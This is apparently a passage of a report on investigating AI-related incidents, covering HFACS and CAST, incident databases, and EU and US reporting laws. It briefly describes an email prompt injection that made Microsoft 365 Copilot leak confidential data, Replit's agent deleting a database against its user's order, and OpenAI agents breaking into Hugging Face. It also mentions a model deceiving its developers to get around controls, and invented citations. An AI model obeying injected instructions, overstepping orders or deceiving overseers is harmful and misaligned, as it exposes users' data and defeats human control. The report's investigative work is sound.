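The main benefit is that an investigator who has found an unsafe act still has three levels to examine. The US armed forces use a longer version with more specific codes. Naval Safety Command tells investigators to establish the causes before they look at the codes, and to write down the evidence for each code they choose. If they struggle to do this, the code probably doesn't apply.

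Their codes cover all four factors, with entries for alarm fatigue, intimidation by rank, gaps in training and excessive workload. But they cover AI only thinly. They list over-reliance on automation, along with boredom, as one possible reason for inattention, which doesn't describe a reviewer who reads an output carefully and trusts it because the system is usually right. A single code covers nearly everything that can be wrong with an automated system's design, function, reliability or logic.

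Analysts with the same evidence may also choose different categories. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* measured analysts' agreement on 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.440 to 0.826 across 18 categories, which counts as moderate to substantial agreement.

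Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Wiegmann and Shappell developed the system, known as HFACS, so they have a stake in the result. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that only six of the papers had specifically tested agreement between coders, and that five of those found HFACS unreliable. In three of them, he argued, overall agreement looked acceptable only because coders agreed about the many codes that clearly did not apply.

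Percentage agreement can be high even when two coders choose mostly different codes. Suppose each chooses five of 147 codes for an accident and they have only one in common. They agree on that code and on the 138 that neither chose, so they agree on 139 of 147, or 95%, but their kappa is only about 0.17.

Shappell replied that the problem lay in the 147 subcategories the armed forces had added, not in the original 19 categories. A test of the original categories partly supports him. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course to classify 95 causes of real accidents, and found HFACS reliable overall. But Ergai's 2013 dissertation on this research lists five categories that fell below the minimum standard. They include decision errors and inadequate supervision,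 which both matter a great deal when a reviewer has approved a wrong output.

The participants also received a list of causes, whereas real investigators have to find the causes themselves and may disagree about those too. Two analysts should therefore code an incident separately and report where they differ. Even perfect agreement would not prove them right, since they could share the same hindsight bias.

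### Tracing failures of control with CAST

An analyst using Leveson's method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), investigates why the controls that should have prevented the harm did not work. She first states what those controls had to ensure, for instance that no patient receives a dose based on an outdated weight. She then draws a diagram of who or what controls whom, from the regulator and the supplier through the hospital's managers to the pharmacist and the AI system. The diagram also shows what feedback each level receives from the one below.

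She asks what each person and organisation in the diagram was responsible for, did and knew, and why their actions seemed reasonable to them. She then looks for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication between departments or a gradual increase in workload. At Kenwood, she would look closely at the safety staff who cancelled the alert, because the published accounts mention no signal that would have shown them someone else was still acting on the image.

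An analyst using HFACS could record this as a communication problem, but CAST makes the missing feedback easier to see. CAST is less useful for estimating how much each problem mattered. Its results depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system and whether suppliers and regulators agree to talk to her. Causes are also harder to count across many incidents because CAST has no fixed list of categories.

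Techniques based on system theory also take skill, and IOGP says that experienced researchers are their usual users. Young reports that investigators tend to prefer a few familiar methods. He adds that researchers have often tested a similar technique, Accimap, on finished accident reports. In such tests, researchers can only rearrange what the original investigators found. A better test would give two teams the same new incident, have only one team use the technique being tested, and compare the evidence they collected.

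### Incidents that involve AI agents

HFACS and CAST predate today's AI agents. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for agent incidents that divides the causes into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next. These include the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors depend on the situation and include vague requests and access to more tools than the task needs. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term does not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

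The framework helps an investigator see which records she lacks. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public information shows that Copilot's filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might help settle this, though Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

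The framework's main gap is that it leaves out the human supervisor. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, its access to live data was a contextual factor under the framework, and its failure to follow his order was a cognitive error. The framework has no category for what Lemkin could see before the deletion or whether he had any chance to stop it. An investigator who relied on the framework alone could explain the agent's behaviour in detail without learning why its supervisor did not catch the mistake. She would have to add the tests for training, interface, authority and time pressure.

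### Matching recommendations to causes

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people's behaviour. IOGP's version puts removing the hazard or the task first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then engineering controls, with administrative controls such as rules and procedures near the bottom. For the pharmacist, software that blocks dose calculations based on an outdated weight would be an engineering control, while a written instruction to staff to check the weight would be an administrative one. Young calls new procedures and warnings "sticking plasters", but he also warns against simply automating the person out of the process.

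Investigators still need to diagnose the cause when they use the ranking, because a redesigned screen will not help staff who saw the error but were afraid to report it. Each recommendation should name the factor it addresses and the result that would show it had worked, such as staff catching a larger share of planted errors without rejecting more correct outputs. If a cause is only probable, the organisation can start with a remedy that is cheap and easy to reverse. An engineering change may take months, so the organisation may also need a temporary measure, such as a second pharmacist for high-risk drugs.

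### What remains unproved at Kenwood

At Kenwood, the inspector general's best-supported finding concerns the interface, but according to The Banner, the inspector concluded only that zooming in "could cause" a user to miss the cancellation. Fifteen people received the alert, and those who had not helped to cancel it can serve as a comparison group. The principal's account becomes much more convincing if most of them missed the cancellation on similar phones, while the layout explains less than it seems to if most of them noticed it. Investigators could also search the thousands of earlier alerts for other principals who had acted on a cancelled one. Press accounts of the findings mention neither check.

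Without the missing attendance logs, it is unclear whether the principal attended training. The district also has an Omnilert course online. If it was available before the incident, access records could show whether she had opened it. But neither kind of record would show that she knew what to do about an alert after school hours. The best test of such training would have been to ask other principals in the county, without warning, what they would do. The district sensibly retrained them all within weeks, so a test now would measure the new course. Investigators would have to run the test in another district with similar software and training.

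To show that the police deferred to authority, investigators would still need evidence that the police had doubts. They could ask whether the resource officer knew that principals received alerts only for awareness, as Baltimore County Public Schools put it. If he did, he had a reason to ask whether safety staff had confirmed this one. The role of time pressure is equally uncertain. Phone records could show whether the principal waited several minutes for safety staff to answer or gave up after a few seconds.

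There is also no proof that a clearer cancellation would have stopped the principal, since the enlarged image had not reassured her. Researchers could show principals elsewhere the same image with the cancellation printed across it and ask whether they would still contact the police. If hardly any would, the district's best remedy is a clearer message, but if half would, it should first change who receives the images.

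## What reporting laws, records and incident databases reveal

Nobody knows how often inadequate training, misleading interfaces, deference and time pressure contribute to AI incidents. An inspector with access to witnesses could not determine what role they played at Kenwood, and researchers who count causes across many incidents usually have only press reports. Two recent studies used language models to classify more than a thousand incidents each. Neither established how often these factors contribute, although one reported a figure, 83%, that could easily be mistaken for that frequency.

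### The study behind the 83% figure

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The researchers used GPT-5, a language model, to identify from news reports the incidents that happened at work, which left 286. Of these, 214 involved at least one of 171 tasks on the researchers' list, such as gathering legal research.

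The researchers asked 202 workers who knew these tasks what they would want from an AI system that performed them. The workers chose one trait from each of 12 opposite pairs, such as practical or imaginative. For each task in each incident, GPT-5 then judged whether the system had shown a given trait, such as being too imaginative, and whether the opposite trait would have prevented the incident. The researchers blamed a mismatch if GPT-5 answered yes to both and the workers had preferred the opposite trait. By this test, a mismatch between the system and the workers' needs caused 179 of the 214 incidents, or 83.6%.

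This is not a rate of human-factors failure. When a lawyer cites a case in a court filing that a chatbot invented, the incident counts as a mismatch because lawyers want a practical research tool, the chatbot was imaginative, and there would have been no false citation without the invention. But the incident would also not have happened if the lawyer had looked up the case. The researchers did not ask GPT-5 about that, and they acknowledge that their method does not rule out other causes. An incident can have several necessary causes, so a mismatch in 83% of incidents would be compatible with a missed human check in 90% of them.

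The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the mismatched tasks, was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one. A wrong answer is almost by definition imprecise, so part of the 83% may reflect little more than the AI making a mistake. None of the 12 pairs concerns a reviewer's training, workload or fear of a manager. Two are more relevant, because a system is easier to overrule when it explains its decisions and is open to challenge. Among ten incidents that involved analysing employment records, seven had a system that was too fast to be explainable and seven had one that was too definitive. One of the ten involved Amazon's automated system for managing delivery drivers, which dismissed some drivers with little human involvement.

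Two researchers checked GPT-5's answers on 100 incidents and agreed with nearly all of them (Cohen's kappa 0.90). The researchers read the same reports as the model and had already seen its answers. Their agreement means they found the answers reasonable, but it cannot establish that the answers were right, because a news report rarely contains enough information to say what would have happened with a different system.

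The percentage also leaves out 72 workplace incidents that matched none of the listed tasks. The share among all 286 would be 63% if none of those involved a mismatch and 88% if all of them did.

### Did developers cause 74% of the mismatches?

Several of the study's figures disagree with one another:

| Quantity | One figure in the paper | Another figure, or the result of the paper's own numbers |
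|---|---|---|
| Material analysed | 1,524 reports of incidents | 1,256 incidents in 6,163 news items |
| Workplace incidents dropped for lack of a matching task | 66 | 72 (286 − 214) |
| News items about the mismatched incidents | 720 | 790 |
| Incidents caused by a mismatch | 83.4% | 83.6% (179 of 214) |
| Mismatched tasks attributed to developers | 73.6% | 77.5% (293 of 378) |

Most of these differences are too small to affect the conclusions. The last row has a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because the study has no direct evidence of what these systems' developers intended. It instead surveyed 197 other developers in the United States about which traits they would prefer. If those developers preferred a trait that workers did not want, and the system in the incident had shown it, the study attributed the mismatch to developers.

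The 74% is evidence that developers and workers want different things from AI, but not that developers were at fault in three-quarters of the cases. Similarly, a survey of architects' tastes could not show who left the fire door out of a particular building, because the architect might have drawn one and the owner might have removed it to save money. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues themselves write that developers' choices reflect their employers' priorities, such as speed.

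### Counting overreliance

Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify whether 1,339 incidents from the same database involved overreliance, based on each incident's title and short description. All three models classified 147 of the incidents (11%) as involving overreliance.

One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The published accuracy figures imply these results:

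| | Researcher: overreliance | Researcher: no overreliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models said yes | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| At least one model said no | 11 | 52 | 63 |

The models and the researcher found the same number of cases in the sample, but this does not make 11% a good estimate for the whole database, because flagged incidents made up a much larger share of the sample than of the database. If the researcher was right and the sample was typical of each group, about 103 of the 147 flagged incidents involved overreliance, as did about 208 of the other 1,192 (11 in every 63). The total would be about 311, or 23% of the database, and the models would have missed two-thirds of them. Because the sample contained so few incidents, the true share could easily be anywhere from 17% to 33%.

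Even this estimate needs caution, because the paper's text puts the share of the sample that came from flagged incidents at half, while its table puts it at 37%. The models also had instructions to count cases in which an organisation used AI as the sole decision-maker, where there may have been no reviewer to rely on it too much. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

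### What such counts leave out

Most databases contain incidents that journalists chose to cover. Invented citations in lawyers' filings are easy to report because judges publish their rulings, whereas a pharmacist who approves a slightly wrong dose may never learn of the error. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attributed almost no incidents (0.4% of mismatched tasks) to systems that were polite at the expense of honesty. They warn that such failures may take time to surface or may not be newsworthy. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that flattery by AI systems is harmless at work.

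Reports that do appear often omit the cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, observe that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. They developed a method for experts to infer technical causes from public reports and tried it on 41 incidents. Slightly more than half of the labels were "potential" rather than "known". If experts are so often unsure of the technical cause, they probably know even less about what a reviewer was thinking. The labels covered only technical failures, though the researchers planned to add other perspectives.

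The databases also contain few near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other hazardous industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely used system for this. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Organisations that discourage such reports would lose much of their information about errors that staff caught in time.

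Finally, incident databases do not count the occasions when people used AI without harm. Suppose that reviewers were rushed in 60 of 100 incidents. If 60% of all reviews are rushed, haste has not raised the risk at all. If only 20% are, a rushed review is six times as likely to end in an incident as an unhurried one:

(60 / 20) / (40 / 80) = 6

Even a database that recorded every cause perfectly would not distinguish these two situations, because that requires measuring how people work on ordinary days.

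### The EU AI Act

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which distinguishes providers, who develop or sell a system, from deployers, who use it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of medical devices.

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, covers all systems. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "support the development" of literacy, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that the stricter duty did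 not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular. Employers can now probably comply by giving staff a lecture. Because the evidence for general courses is weak, the change may reduce safety only slightly, but it also removes a reason for employers to find out what staff have learned.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which few laws mention by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two articles address training, interfaces and authority. Neither sets a minimum time per case, though a court might decide that "necessary support" includes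 enough time to check the system's output.

The 2026 amendment delayed both articles without rewording them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission can limit Article 14 for these products if other EU law gives equivalent protection.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but not near misses. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, providers under the exclusive supervision of the EU's AI Office must report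 to it directly.

The artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Article 73* lists the duty as applying from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duty may therefore bind hardly anyone before then.

Once it applies, Article 73 will help investigators by requiring providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. It will help less with human factors, because providers often don't know what happened at the customer's workplace, although Article 26 requires deployers to inform them of serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was a first step towards a standard report. A Commission template that Sidhu and colleagues examined includes the questions "What went wrong with the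 system?" and "What is the likely cause?" A provider could answer both accurately without mentioning that a reviewer had only nine seconds for the review. The OECD's template does include categories for overreliance and human error.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

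Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm results, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition but allows only 72 hours to report. An earlier version would have tied reporting to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

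Almost none of the incidents discussed so far would qualify. A false gun alert, a wrong drug dose and an invented court case are too small, and their immediate cause is usually a product or a workplace rather than the developer of a powerful model. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so only the clause on deception seems relevant, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test was designed to elicit what the agents did.

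The reports would also contain little about the people involved. Under SB 53, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It does not have to include who received an alert or who had the power to stop a test. These laws are meant to warn a state about disasters, and a short report may be enough for that.

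### Which records would exist?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will produce more evidence, but with large gaps:

| Subject | What the AI Act will require | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Overseers with the necessary competence and training | Proof that they can catch this system's errors |
| Screen | A basic description of the user interface in the provider's documentation | The screen as it looked when the person decided |
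| Overrides | The ability to override the system, and automatic logs of relevant events | A record of each person's decision and reasons |
| Authority | Overseers with the necessary authority | What happened to people who used it |
| Workload | Necessary support for overseers | Queue lengths, staffing and time spent on each case |

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. The logs of these systems must show who verified each result. Legislators could extend this rule to other high-risk systems and add the time of the decision, which would let an investigator estimate how long people spend on each case.

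Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a lawsuit, since the Kenwood students sued almost 13 months after the alert, or for comparing an incident with normal work in the same season a year earlier. Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to keep records such as design changes, approvals and escalation procedures. Those records would show, for instance, when a district added principals to an alert list and who agreed to it.

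### A strike that nobody can classify

On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024) cites Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that machine-learning algorithms helped narrow down the targets. She told Bloomberg (2024) that AI helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI.

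One strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian that night and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI was the source of the error. A Central Command spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but also that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

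The second answer makes the first much less informative, because an inquiry will find no indication of AI use if nobody recorded it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's civilian harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the targeting technology.

It is therefore unknown whether al-Rawi's death was an AI incident, so nobody can count it for or against the claim that AI makes targeting safer. If AI did suggest the target, the missing record also means nobody can find out what the human checker saw or how long the check took. It is also unknown whether the case of the school in Minab was an AI incident.

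A simple record of AI use should be feasible. Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products generated with AI. Investigators would also need the file on each strike to identify the products that planners used.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual reports on civilian casualties whether AI was involved. Current law does not require this, according to Military Times. The Pentagon might struggle to do it well, since its inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended. The EU's AI Act does not offer a model because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

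### What transport investigators can demand

Airliners carry a flight data recorder that keeps at least 25 hours of measurements, including which automatic modes were active, so investigators rarely have to ask whether the autopilot was on. The NTSB can enter an accident site, inspect records, test equipment and subpoena documents and testimony. US law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to withhold information.

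Aviation investigators still lose evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the event before anyone secured it. Congress required 25-hour recorders later that year. The NTSB has also recommended cockpit cameras for more than two decades, because they would show what pilots could see on their displays. Pilots' unions object to the loss of privacy, and US airliners do not have to carry the cameras.

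No equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates AI incidents in general. Authorities that enforce the AI Act will be able to demand documents from providers and, under certain conditions, source code. But because they determine whether a company broke the law, its employees may be more guarded with them than with an investigator who cannot punish anyone. Investigators who depend on a company's cooperation can be limited to an even narrower view. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident did not cover how OpenAI's staff responded, whereas the NTSB can examine an airline's managers as well as its aircraft.

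Investigators also cannot use legal powers to obtain a record that nobody made. An equivalent of a flight recorder for AI review could automatically save the details an investigator needs about each case, such as the screen version and queue length. If each record took 10 kilobytes, a hospital with 1,000 reviews a day would need less than 4 gigabytes of storage a year.

Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than storage because the records would show how fast each employee works and could contain patients' data. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after an organisation has removed their names. A hospital could follow aviation's example and let investigators use the records while barring managers from using them to rank staff.
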